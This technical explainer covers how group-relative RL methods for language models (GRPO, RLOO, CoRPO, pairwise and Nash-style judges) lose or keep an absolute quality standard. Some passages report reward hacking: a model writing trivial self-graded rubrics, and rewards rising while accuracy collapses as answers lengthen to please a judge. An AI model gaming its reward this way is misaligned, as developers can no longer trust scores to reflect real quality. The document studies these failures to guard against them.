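# Grading a model against its own outputs, and what keeps the standard fixed

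## Relative and absolute grading, and how a model learns from its own samples

Relative grading compares a piece of work with other pieces, while absolute grading measures it against a standard that doesn't depend on them. Suppose an outside examiner would give four weak essays 20, 25, 30 and 35 marks out of 100, and four strong ones 80, 85, 90 and 95. If each set is ranked separately, both get the same ranks, first to fourth. In both sets, the marks are also 7.5 below, 2.5 below, 2.5 above and 7.5 above the set's average. Someone who sees only the ranks, or only these distances from the average, can't tell which set is better.

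Developers often train language models on marks of this kind. The model writes several answers to one question, a grader scores or compares them, and training makes the model more likely to write the ones that ranked higher. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, used one such method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), to train the specialist models that it then merged into its V4 series. The training signal ranks the answers against each other but doesn't show how good or safe any of them is. If developers want answers to meet a certain standard of quality or safety, that standard has to come from elsewhere in the set-up. An anchor is anything outside the current model that keeps such a standard in place during training.

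In educational testing, a norm-referenced mark reports a position within a group of test-takers, as a percentile does. A criterion-referenced mark reports what the test-taker can do, measured against a stated standard, as in a driving test, which everyone or nobody may pass. *Norm- vs. criterion-referenced in assessment*, by the American test maker NWEA, uses these names for ways of comparing scores rather than for tests, since one test can support both. Which comparison is useful depends on the decision. A school choosing its "best" mathematics students for a special programme needs a norm-referenced one because, as Popham (2011) observes in *Popham on the Types of Test*, "best" is a relative word. Most classroom teachers need to know what their students can and can't do, which calls for a criterion-referenced one. Similarly, a developer needs a norm-referenced comparison to choose the better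 of two drafts, but a criterion-referenced one to decide whether an answer is fit to show to anyone.

### One training step

The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A training step begins by sampling a handful of answers to a prompt from the current policy, called the group. A judge then grades the group, giving each answer a number called its reward. The judge can be a person, a program that runs tests on the answer, or another language model.

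Training first subtracts a baseline from the reward, and the result is called the advantage. In GRPO, the baseline is the group's average reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) writes the update as the product of the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make an answer more likely and a number for how good the answer was. When that number is the advantage, training makes answers above the baseline more likely and answers below it less likely. If the essays were a model's samples and the examiner's marks their rewards, the 35-mark essay and the 95-mark essay would both get an advantage of +7.5.

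Subtracting the group's average reward discards the absolute level, but it steadies the update, because rewards from a handful of samples are noisy. Lambert shows that a baseline that does not depend on the particular answer leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged, so over many steps the policy still moves towards higher reward and not merely towards beating the other samples. Older methods trained a second network to predict the expected reward and used the prediction as the baseline. Using the group average instead saves memory because it needs no second network.

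What the subtraction does change is the meaning of a single advantage. *RLP* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning during pretraining, works through a group of four sampled "thoughts" whose rewards are all negative, meaning that each one made the model worse at predicting the next piece of text than it was without any thought. The thoughts above the group's average still get positive advantages. The update is sound, in that expected reward goes up, but a positive advantage in this case means only that a thought is "less harmful than its peers". (Harm here is bad prediction and has nothing to do with safety.)

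When all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this happens no matter how many of the answers are wrong. Four wrong answers with equal scores leave the policy unchanged, just as four perfect ones do.

Most versions of the step also limit how far the policy can move, and they do so in two ways that are easy to confuse. Clipping caps the change relative to the policy that sampled the current group. That policy is itself only a step or so old, so clipping slows the movement without tying it to anything. The other device is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability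 distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The divergence is the average, over answers $y$ sampled from the current policy $\pi$ for the prompt $x$, of the answer's log-probability under $\pi$ minus its log-probability under the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. If the reference policy splits its probability evenly between two answers and training shifts the split to 90–10, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows quickly when the current policy often gives answers that the reference policy almost never gives.

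The penalty is a rather indirect anchor. It discourages drift from an earlier model, so it protects whatever quality and safety that model had but cannot add what that model lacked. It is also optional, and Lambert reports that many training set-ups for reasoning models switch it off entirely.

Best-of-n uses the same sampling and judging but doesn't update the model. The system samples n answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest, even if all of them are weak. Selection can still find better answers, even when the model judges its own work. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, had small Qwen3 models write several stories per prompt, compare every pair, and keep the story with the most wins. With GPT-5.2 as the outside judge, the chosen stories beat single draws more than half the time from n = 2 onwards, and the margin grew with n and model size. So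 a model's ranking of its own work can hold information that its average output does not, which is the main reason for training on such rankings.

### Fixed scores, fixed comparisons and a judge that moves

How much of the absolute standard remains after this step depends on the judge, particularly on whether it gives scores or only comparisons and whether it stays the same.

The simplest case is a fixed judge that gives absolute scores. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes two examples among the methods it compares against. In one, a language model rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1, is the reward. In the other, the judge also sees a reference answer written by an expert or a stronger model. In both, only the baseline that each reward is compared with during training is relative. The judge and its instructions set the standard, and a reference answer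 makes it more specific. A program that runs tests on code can also serve as a fixed judge, with less room for interpretation.

A fixed judge is still not enough if rescaling its scores hides failures before the update. Some methods score an answer on several criteria and rescale each criterion within the group before adding them up. If the rescaling maps the lowest score in the group to 0 and the highest to 1, then scores of 0.1 and 0.2 on an essential requirement become a complete failure and a complete success. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) warns that this can give an answer full credit on an essential criterion that every answer in the group fails.

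A fixed judge may instead give only comparisons. In their main method, Motwani and colleagues freeze a copy of the starting model and have it compare the answers in a group two at a time. An answer's reward on a given criterion is its win rate, the share of the other answers that it beats. As long as each pair has one winner, the win rates in every group average one half, regardless of how good the answers are or how long training has run. The policy can still improve, because the frozen judge keeps applying the same criteria and training keeps moving the policy towards the answers it ranks highest. But the average reward doesn't show whether the policy has improved, and the reward sets no minimum standard of quality.

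Preference data from people has the same limit. Lambert notes that the "chosen" answer in a pair is often just the clearer, safer or less incorrect of the two, and sometimes both are wrong. An anchor for comparisons has to come from outside the group. It could be a fixed answer of known quality to compare every new answer against. Motwani and colleagues do something similar in their evaluation, where outside judges compare the trained model with the model it started from. This measures progress but does not feed into the reward.

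The least stable arrangement is a judge that changes with the policy. In *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, the critic is a copy of the policy's own weights and compares the policy's reasoning paths with one another. The paper lists as one advantage that the critic's standard stays close to the policy's own ability. But a standard that changes with the policy gives it no fixed level to meet. *AudioRSI* also uses a second, equally weighted reward for whether the final answer is correct.

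*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) has the model write its own grading criteria before it answers, then rewards it for meeting them. The paper identifies a risk that the model will exploit this by writing a short list of trivial criteria. To keep the standard fixed, the method also grades the answer against a "gold" rubric from outside the model. Without that rubric, the method becomes fully self-supervised.

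A standard that a model writes for itself need not be worse, at least at the start. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), agents whose policy wrote and applied its own criteria succeeded on 72.26% of tasks on average, against 73.10% when the much larger model Kimi did both, a difference within the noise between runs. When the researchers then trained the criteria-writing, their results favoured grounding it in pairs of attempts, one verified as a success and the other as a failure, so an outside check anchors the standard there too.

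Some methods treat the answer that most of the model's samples agree on as correct and reward agreement with it. This answer, called a pseudo-label, also acts as a moving judge, even if nobody calls it one, because the majority can change when the policy changes. The possible anchors are much the same: some questions with known answers, or a frozen model that supplies the labels.

Whether the judge changes during training matters more than whether it is "the model itself". The judge in *Rubric Curriculum RL* starts as the same model as the policy, but it stays frozen while the policy trains, so its preferences on any saved pair of stories don't change. If the developers instead used a copy of the policy that they refreshed at every step, the judge would start from the same weights, but its preferences could change during training.

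### Four things that drift can mean

People who worry about these methods often say that the standard "drifts", which can refer to at least four different events that need different checks.

A judge's scores may rise even when the work hasn't changed. This is called leniency drift, and it can be detected by saving a set of answers and having the judge score them again later. If the judge adds ten marks to each of the four weak essays, the group's average also rises by ten, so the advantages used in training stay the same. But uniform leniency still distorts anything that relies on the raw score, such as a chart of progress or a pass mark that decides which answers go into the next round's training data.

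A judge's ranking of answers may change, so that it starts to place a flattering answer above a careful one it used to rank higher. This directly affects the update. The average score can stay flat while it happens, so detecting it requires repeating old comparisons and counting the reversals. Such a change isn't always a fault. Motwani and colleagues change the ranking deliberately by adding a new criterion every 100 steps and giving it half the total weight, so that the policy has less time to exploit any single criterion.

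The policy may narrow, putting more of its probability on a few kinds of answer. The usual measure is entropy, which falls as the distribution becomes more concentrated. In the same study, a model trained on scores from a fixed rubric had an entropy ratio of 0.73 on one writing benchmark, against 0.93 for the model trained with comparisons and changing criteria. Training is meant to cause some narrowing, especially where a question has one right answer. Narrowing becomes a problem when the samples in a group are so alike that they all score the same, because the model then learns nothing from the group. Narrowing that comes with a fall in true quality is collapse.

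Finally, true quality or safety may fall, whatever the scores do. Lambert calls the general pattern over-optimization, in which optimizing an imperfect measure first improves the thing it stands for and then makes it worse. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), an engineer's account of failed and repaired training runs, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The book deals with rewards computed by a program, which might be expected to be more reliable. Motwani and colleagues saw a milder version in a run where both the rubric and the judge were fixed. The reward rose almost to its ceiling, while the trained model's win rate against the original fluctuated without consistent improvement. Freezing a judge deals with leniency and changes in ranking, but the policy can still narrow and learn what the judge fails to notice.

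## Scoring each answer against the group average

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so the overall level of the rewards doesn't affect training. This does less damage than one might expect if the judge is fixed, but the lost level matters in some cases.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper in which DeepSeek introduced GRPO, defines the advantage of answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ as

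$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},\qquad \bar r=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. A close relative, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), compares each answer with the average of the other answers only, and doesn't divide:

$$A_i=r_i-b_i,\qquad b_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j.$$

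Leaving an answer's own reward out of the group average, as RLOO does, only changes the scale of its advantage. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that an answer's distance from the full group average is always $(G-1)/G$ times its RLOO advantage, where $G$ is the group size. In a group of four, that factor is three quarters for every answer, and a higher learning rate makes up the difference.

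Neither formula reflects whether a group is weak or strong overall. Rewards of (2, 3, 3, 4) and (7, 8, 8, 9) both differ from their group averages by (−1, 0, 0, 1), and RLOO gives (−1.33, 0, 0, 1.33) for both. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't restore the difference in level, because both groups have the same spread.

Dividing by $\sigma$ also removes information about how large the gaps between rewards are. Rewards of (0, 0, 0, 0.01) and (0, 0, 0, 1) both become about (−0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73). Most implementations add a tiny constant to $\sigma$ or set a minimum value for it to avoid dividing by zero, but this only limits the scaling when the gaps are about as small as the constant.

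### Why a fixed judge is still an anchor

Suppose each reward depends only on its own answer. Write $s_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ for the direction that makes answer $y_i$ more likely. The expected contribution of that answer to the update is

$$\mathbb{E}[(r_i-b_i)\,s_i]=\mathbb{E}[r_i s_i]-\mathbb{E}[b_i]\,\mathbb{E}[s_i]=\mathbb{E}[r_i s_i].$$

The first step works because the policy samples the answers independently, so the others' average $b_i$ has no connection with $y_i$. The second works because $\mathbb{E}[s_i]$ is zero:

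$$\mathbb{E}[s_i]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Probabilities always sum to one, so no update can make every answer more likely. The remaining term, $\mathbb{E}[r_i s_i]$, is the gradient of the expected reward, which training would follow with no baseline. The group average gives the same direction, scaled by $(G-1)/G$. If the judge scored answers by comparing them with one another, $b_i$ would depend on $y_i$ and the proof would fail.

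A fixed judge's scores still set the standard over many groups, even though no single advantage shows it. Suppose a policy's answers to some prompt usually score 3 and occasionally score 8. In most groups, the 3s are compared only with each other. When a group includes an 8, that answer gets a large positive advantage and the 3s get negative ones. As 8s become more common, the average rises, and a 3 then gets a negative advantage in nearly every group.

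### What the subtraction buys

Suppose a policy chooses between two answers with equal probability, and the judge scores them 8 and 9. Let the policy's only parameter be the log-odds of the better answer. With no baseline, sampling the better answer pushes the parameter up by 4.5, and sampling the worse one pushes it down by 4. The average push is +0.25, which is correct, but the individual pushes vary so much that it takes many samples to estimate. If training first subtracts the average score of 8.5 from each score, either sample pushes the parameter up by exactly 0.25.

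Subtracting the average score of answers to the same question also removes the effect of the question's difficulty. A raw score depends on both how well the policy answered and how easy the question was, and a running average over all prompts can't separate the two. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found in *Back to Basics* that RLOO, which uses a baseline specific to each prompt, was much more effective than a running average.

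Older methods used a second network for the baseline, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* adds that this network is hard to train because it has to make a prediction at every token, while the judge usually scores only the finished answer.

Some judges' scores have no meaningful absolute level for the group average to remove. Developers often train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same question, using a loss that depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a question would leave that loss unchanged. In *OR Else*, Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) therefore don't count a positive score from such a model as a success, since its zero isn't calibrated. *DeepSeekMath* presents the group average as a good match for these reward models. That seems right, but changing the baseline won't supply an absolute standard, so a developer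 who wants one needs a different judge.

### Small groups

The proof is about averages over many groups, but each training step uses only one group per prompt, typically of 4 to 16 answers. The average of so few rewards is a rough estimate of the policy's average score. In about half of all groups, the estimate is too low by chance, which makes every answer in the group look better than it is.

With pass/fail rewards, many groups also give no training signal because all the answers pass or all fail. If the policy passes with probability $p$, this happens to a group of $G$ answers with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each. With groups of eight, 44% of prompts would give no signal, and with groups of 64, 17% still would give none. The model solved 11.2% of the problems in all 64 attempts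 or in none, and no realistic group size would help much with those.

Training code often discards such groups, which distorts the advantages in the groups it keeps. Suppose the policy solves a problem one time in ten. About 43% of groups of eight then contain no success and are discarded. Each remaining group has at least one success, so its average is at least 12.5%, above the true rate of 10%, and all its advantages are too low. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, prove that this always happens when the success rate is below $1/G$, and that advantages are too high on very easy prompts. They conclude that the model learns too little from hard questions.

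The result is narrower than their title suggests. The estimate is unbiased across all groups, as they acknowledge. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing, so leaving them out multiplies the expected update for a prompt by a constant without changing its direction, at least before any division by the standard deviation. This changes how much weight different prompts get.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

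Unlike the subtraction, the division changes the training objective. Bay and Yearick explain that with pass/fail rewards and large groups, GRPO raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on a prompt. A method without the division raises the average of $p$. The division therefore weights a small gain in success rate by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%.

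Both objectives are highest when the policy solves every prompt, so the division mostly affects which prompts improve first. It can help with hard prompts. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 prompts, each with a one-parameter policy, the average success rate on the hardest quarter reached 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it.

Pass/fail rewards also limit how much dividing by the standard deviation can distort the scores. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, reports that the standard deviation lies between 0.354 and 0.535 in a group of eight with both passes and failures. The division can therefore boost one such group at most 1.51 times as much as another.

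Graded rewards have no such limit. If seven answers tie and the eighth scores slightly higher, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35 each, as if it were the only success among eight. In the recommender setting, that small difference might only reflect which users happened to respond. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch would avoid this, because a group whose scores barely differ would then get advantages close to zero.

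Smaller groups lose even more. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between their scores. *GDPO* (2026) gives the example of a reward that adds up two criteria. A pair of answers scoring 0 and 1 gets the same advantages as a pair scoring 0 and 2, so meeting both criteria earns no more than meeting one.

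The experiments mostly agree with this account. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results when the scores were dense and noisy, but made little difference on maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the update's noise that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. In *AMDKernelVault* (2026), which trains models to write fast code for graphics chips, training on graded rewards collapsed with the division and became stable without it.

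### When every answer fails

Pass/fail rewards prevent a failed answer from having a positive advantage. A failed answer gets 0, the lowest possible reward, so the group's average can't be lower than its reward.

With this scoring, the policy learns nothing when every answer fails, which happens most often on the prompts it most needs to learn from. If the first few answers (five, say) all fail, *EFRame* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) draws about 20 more at a higher temperature, which makes the samples more varied, and trains only on any successes among them. It discards over 95% of the extra samples.

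Solving this with partial credit takes fewer resources. *AMDKernelVault* gives 0.4 to a program that compiles but produces wrong results, and 0 to one that doesn't compile. When the scores in a failed group differ, the least bad answer gets a positive advantage. The designers want this because a program has to compile before it can be correct. The proof above shows that rewarding the least bad answer is right as long as the scores among failures track what the developer cares about.

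Differences between a judge's scores often don't reflect differences in quality. A language model that gives one wrong answer 3 out of 10 and another 2 may be reacting to length or a confident tone. *PAPO* (2026) describes a run that used a graded rubric score directly as the reward. Accuracy rose to 44.0% over the first 300 steps, then the answers became much longer because longer answers scored higher. Past step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps while the reward reached its maximum of 1.0. *PAPO* suggests that long, wrong answers were getting positive advantages within their groups and so became more common. That probably contributed, but a judge that ends up giving wrong answers full marks would mislead training whatever baseline was used.

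### CoRPO: a floor under the baseline

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, try to stop GRPO from rewarding failures by setting a minimum for the baseline. Let $c$ be the lowest reward that counts as correct. A failed answer with reward $r$ gets a positive advantage exactly when

$$\bar r<r<c.$$

CoRPO replaces the group average with

$$b=\max(c,\bar r).$$

While the group's average is below the threshold, the threshold is the baseline and every failure has a negative advantage. Once the average passes the threshold, the method works like GRPO and scores correct answers relative to each other.

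They tested this by training Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, as a verifier. The model reads a question with two candidate solutions, one right and one wrong, and rates each −2, −1, 1 or 2 by how confident it is that the solution is correct. The reward is 1 if the right solution's rating is higher by 3 or 4, 0.5 if it is higher by 1 or 2, −1 if it is tied or lower by up to 2, and −2 if it is lower by more than 2. The threshold is 0.

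In one of their examples the model rated the right solution −1 and the wrong one 1, which earned a reward of −1. The group's average was −1.125, so GRPO gave this backwards verdict an advantage of +0.125. CoRPO would give it −1. A group of four with the same average shows what happens to the other answers, leaving out the division:

| Reward | GRPO advantage | CoRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.625 | +0.5 |
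| −1 | +0.125 | −1 |
| −2 | −0.875 | −2 |
| −2 | −0.875 | −2 |

The failure that GRPO rewarded is now penalized, but the one correct verdict is also reinforced less than a third as strongly as before. In a representative batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of the answers were failures with positive advantages.

Garg and colleagues trained separate verifiers on coding and on maths, then tested each on both. In the results below, pass@16 is the percentage of problems the model got right at least once in 16 attempts, and mean@16 is its average accuracy over those attempts.

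| Trained on | Tested on | pass@16, GRPO | pass@16, CoRPO | mean@16, GRPO | mean@16, CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 87.8 | 87.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Coding | Maths | 88.8 | 90.1 | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Maths | Maths | 89.3 | 88.4 | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Maths | Coding | 83.4 | 83.9 | 47.0 | 47.2 |

CoRPO did slightly worse than GRPO in the domain it trained on and slightly better in the other one. The pattern is consistent, but the differences are small. The maths test had 157 problems, so the gain from 88.8% to 90.1% is about two problems. The contrast is clearest on problems of medium difficulty, where the coding-trained GRPO model led in average accuracy on coding (93.1% to 88.8%) but trailed on maths (78.2% to 82.3%). CoRPO also overtook GRPO outside the training domain within about 100 steps when the group size was only four.

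It is less clear that these gains come from refusing to reward failures. The proof above works for any baseline that doesn't depend on the answer, including a constant. If a prompt is so hard that every group's average falls below the threshold, CoRPO's baseline is a constant, and its expected update points in the same direction as GRPO's. (On prompts where the average is sometimes above the threshold, the match is only approximate.)

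The individual updates do differ, because GRPO makes the least bad of the sampled answers more likely, while CoRPO makes every sampled failure less likely and so shifts probability towards answers that the policy didn't sample. This should keep the policy more varied. Baselines matter mainly because they control how aggressive the updates are, according to theoretical work that Garg and colleagues cite, and their own measurements fit that view. Early in training with CoRPO, answers with positive advantages contributed about 0.3 times as much to the loss as answers with negative ones, while the two contributed roughly equally in GRPO.

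If this is right, CoRPO mainly keeps the policy exploring, and the judge still determines where training leads. Nothing else constrained the policy, since the researchers had switched off the penalty for moving away from a reference policy. They also discarded groups in which every answer got the same reward, so eight equally bad verdicts had no effect on training, although the threshold would have given each of them a negative advantage. Other methods always use a constant instead of the average, partly so that such groups do count.

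Garg and colleagues say that how to choose the threshold is an open question. For the verifier, 0 is the obvious choice, because it separates verdicts that favour the right solution from those that don't. But the method is meant for poorly calibrated rewards, where the developer doesn't know the right threshold. If the threshold is too low, it rarely applies, and if it is too high, almost everything counts as a failure.

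They suggest setting the threshold either at the cutoff a well-calibrated judge would use, or at or slightly above the policy's average reward on tasks of medium difficulty. These two values could easily differ. The average also rises as the policy improves, so a developer who kept resetting the threshold to match it would be back to relative grading.

Coarser scores may help more than a better threshold. When the researchers replaced a 10-point rating scale with the four-point one, CoRPO's average in-domain accuracy rose from 37% to 56%, while pass@16 fell from 85% to 83%.

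### When only a side reward is left

Developers often add a small side reward, for instance for brevity, to the main reward for being correct. Suppose every answer in a group gets the same main reward $m$, and the side reward $q_i$ has a small weight $\lambda$, so that $r_i=m+\lambda q_i$. Then

$$\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}=\frac{\lambda(q_i-\bar q)}{\lambda\sigma_q}=\frac{q_i-\bar q}{\sigma_q},$$

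where $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of the side rewards. The subtraction removes the main reward and the division removes the weight. A side reward that the developer meant as a tie-breaker now produces full-sized advantages, however small its weight. *APR* (2026) describes this for groups in which every answer is correct and only the length differs, and avoids it by discarding them.

The same cancellation happens when every answer is wrong. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, reward answers for agreeing with the majority of the group, and add a bonus of at most 0.05 based on patterns in the model's own token probabilities. They note that the bonus's weight roughly cancels in unanimous groups. Some of those groups will be unanimously wrong, and the bonus then determines which wrong answers become more likely. Even so, one version of the bonus raised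 average accuracy over four benchmarks by 2.08 percentage points compared with rewarding agreement alone.

Side rewards can also distort groups that mix correct and wrong answers. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with three of each. After a length penalty on the correct answers, the rewards are (0.73, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0, 0), and the advantage of the longest correct answer drops from 1 to −0.17, so training makes that answer less likely even though it is correct. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) warns of the same effect when nearly all the answers are correct, because the longer ones then have to fall below the average.

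Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, report the most severe damage. They trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems with a bonus for short correct answers, and in some runs they also applied a length term to wrong answers. When that term had a weight of only 0.01, a thirtieth of the bonus, accuracy on a standard test fell from 88.8% to 65.8% over 1,200 steps, and the average answer shrank from 5,553 tokens to 901. Runs with weights of 0.05 and 0.10 also collapsed.

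They blame this partly on all-wrong groups, where the answers can be compared only by length. This explanation is less certain than the measurements, because their reward formula and their analysis give the length term opposite signs. As written, the formula would favour longer wrong answers. Dropping the term for wrong answers didn't reliably fix the problem. Of two such runs, one ended at 84.4% accuracy and the other at 59.6%. Both kept the bonus for short correct answers, so length could still determine the scores whenever every answer in a group was right.

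## When the reward is itself a comparison

The proof that subtracting the group average does no harm assumed that each answer's reward depends only on that answer. Many judges instead compare two answers and pick the better one. Some developers fit a score to a large collection of such picks and then use it as an ordinary reward. Others skip the score and reward each answer for beating the policy's other answers. Both approaches lose the absolute level, but at different points.

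### Scores without a zero

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer $i$ a score $r_i$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers $i$ to $j$ to

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

A one-point lead means raters prefer the answer 73% of the time, and a two-point lead means 88%. As with the reward models in the previous section, only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to both changes no prediction. Scores of 1 and 0 predict the same votes as −99 and −100, so no number of votes can show which pair is right. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that any two sets of scores that fit the preference probabilities exactly differ only by such a constant, as long as the comparisons link all the answers together.

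Raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, which leaves a separate unknown constant in the scores for each prompt. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) see advantages in also comparing answers to different prompts. That would link the prompts and leave one constant for the whole data set, so the scores could show that a model handles one question better than another. They still wouldn't show whether either answer is acceptable, unless raters could also choose "neither is acceptable".

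None of this matters for picking the best of several answers. As Sun and colleagues point out, any score that ranks them correctly is enough.

Even the size of a gap between scores is hard to interpret. Raters may split evenly because two answers are equally good or because they missed an important difference, as when a fluent answer is subtly misleading. The Bradley–Terry model gives the answers similar scores in both cases. Collecting more votes helps only slowly when raters miss the difference. In Xing's model, halving raters' attention roughly quadruples the minimum number of votes needed to settle which answer is better.

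### A reward curve that can't move

Now suppose the developer skips the scores and rewards each answer with its win rate $w_i$ in the group. The average is always one half, as in the earlier case of a frozen judge, because a group of $K$ answers shares out $K(K-1)/2$ wins and each answer takes part in $K-1$ comparisons:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i=\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{K(K-1)/2}{K-1}=\frac12.$$

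Using ranks as rewards removes even more information. If the best of eight answers gets 1, the worst gets 0 and the rest get evenly spaced values in between, every group has the same average and standard deviation. After GRPO divides by that standard deviation, the advantages are always ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22, whether the eight answers are excellent, useless or nearly identical.

A policy can still improve when trained on such rewards. Suppose it can give only three answers, which an outside examiner marks at 80, 50 and 20 out of 100, and it initially gives each a third of the time. A fixed judge always prefers the better answer, and two copies of the same answer get half a win each. Each update multiplies an answer's probability by its expected win rate and divides the result by the average win rate, which is one half. This is simpler than GRPO's update but also favours answers with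 above-average win rates. The win rates start at 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, so after one update the probabilities are 5/9, 1/3 and 1/9.

| Updates | Average win rate in the group | Average mark | Win rate against an outside answer marked 60 | Average mark if the judge prefers the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.0 | 33% | 50.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 63.3 | 56% | 36.7 |
| 2 | 50% | 73.7 | 80% | 26.3 |
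| 3 | 50% | 78.8 | 96% | 21.2 |

The last column shows the same training with a judge that always picks the worse answer. The policy gets steadily worse, but the average win rate is still 50%. Only a match against an outside opponent, decided by a sound judge, distinguishes the two runs. With the faulty judge, the policy would appear to beat the outside answer 67% of the time at the start and 99% after two updates.

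### Preferences that go in circles

The climb in the table depends on the judge being consistent. Suppose a judge compares answers on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three. From best to worst, the answers rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on clarity, and C, A, B on brevity. The judge then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No scores can represent these preferences, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Models that turn comparisons into scores assume that such cycles don't occur, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that real preferences may contain them.

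If the policy starts with 50% on A and 25% each on B and C, the update from the earlier example makes it cycle. C beats A, the most common answer, so C's share grows, peaking at 63% after five updates. C's growth then favours B, which peaks at 83% after nine updates, and A is back in the lead after twelve. Each version of the policy beats the previous one more often than it loses, so a developer who tested only against the previous version would see steady progress.

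Preferences can mislead without forming a cycle. In an example from Xing, A is the best of three answers, but raters find its advantage hard to notice. They prefer A to each of the others 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. A wins both of its comparisons, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank B first. In-group win rates also rank B first, because B averages 64% and A averages 60%.

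It is less clear how common this is in practice. Xing looked for cycles in 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in preferences, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). The excess is small, and pooling votes from different people and prompts could have produced it. Scores fit these votes quite well. But the votes rank whole models, and cycles among individual answers to one prompt could be more or less common.

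One response to cycles is to give up on scores and treat the comparison as a game. Two players each choose a policy, and a player's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its answer. The two payoffs always sum to one. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a policy $\pi^*$ that no other policy beats more than half the time:

$$P(\pi^*\succ\pi)\ge\tfrac12\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

In the rock-paper-scissors case, the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time. If the judge is consistent, the equilibrium always gives the best answer.

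A game with finitely many answers always has an equilibrium, but a policy that plays only against itself may circle it forever. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore have the policy play against a mixture of its current and past versions. They also add a KL penalty, which gives the game exactly one equilibrium, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains. Munos and colleagues prove that their final policy converges to this equilibrium when the policy is small enough to write out as a table of probabilities, and they tried a version for language models on summarizing text. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use self-play to look for the same kind of solution, which they call a minimax winner, and test their method on continuous control tasks.

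The equilibrium is a more demanding target than beating the other answers in a group, because it covers opponents the policy never samples. But it is still relative. If the only possible answers are worth 8, 5 and 2 marks out of 100, the equilibrium is to give the answer worth 8. The equilibrium is also defined by the judge's preferences, so a flaw that raters don't notice has no effect on it.

### How GRPO turns a group into a tournament

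Some rewards depend on the other answers in the group, such as win rates and the bonuses for differing from other answers that developers use to keep a policy varied. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* works out how GRPO handles any such reward that treats all the other answers alike.

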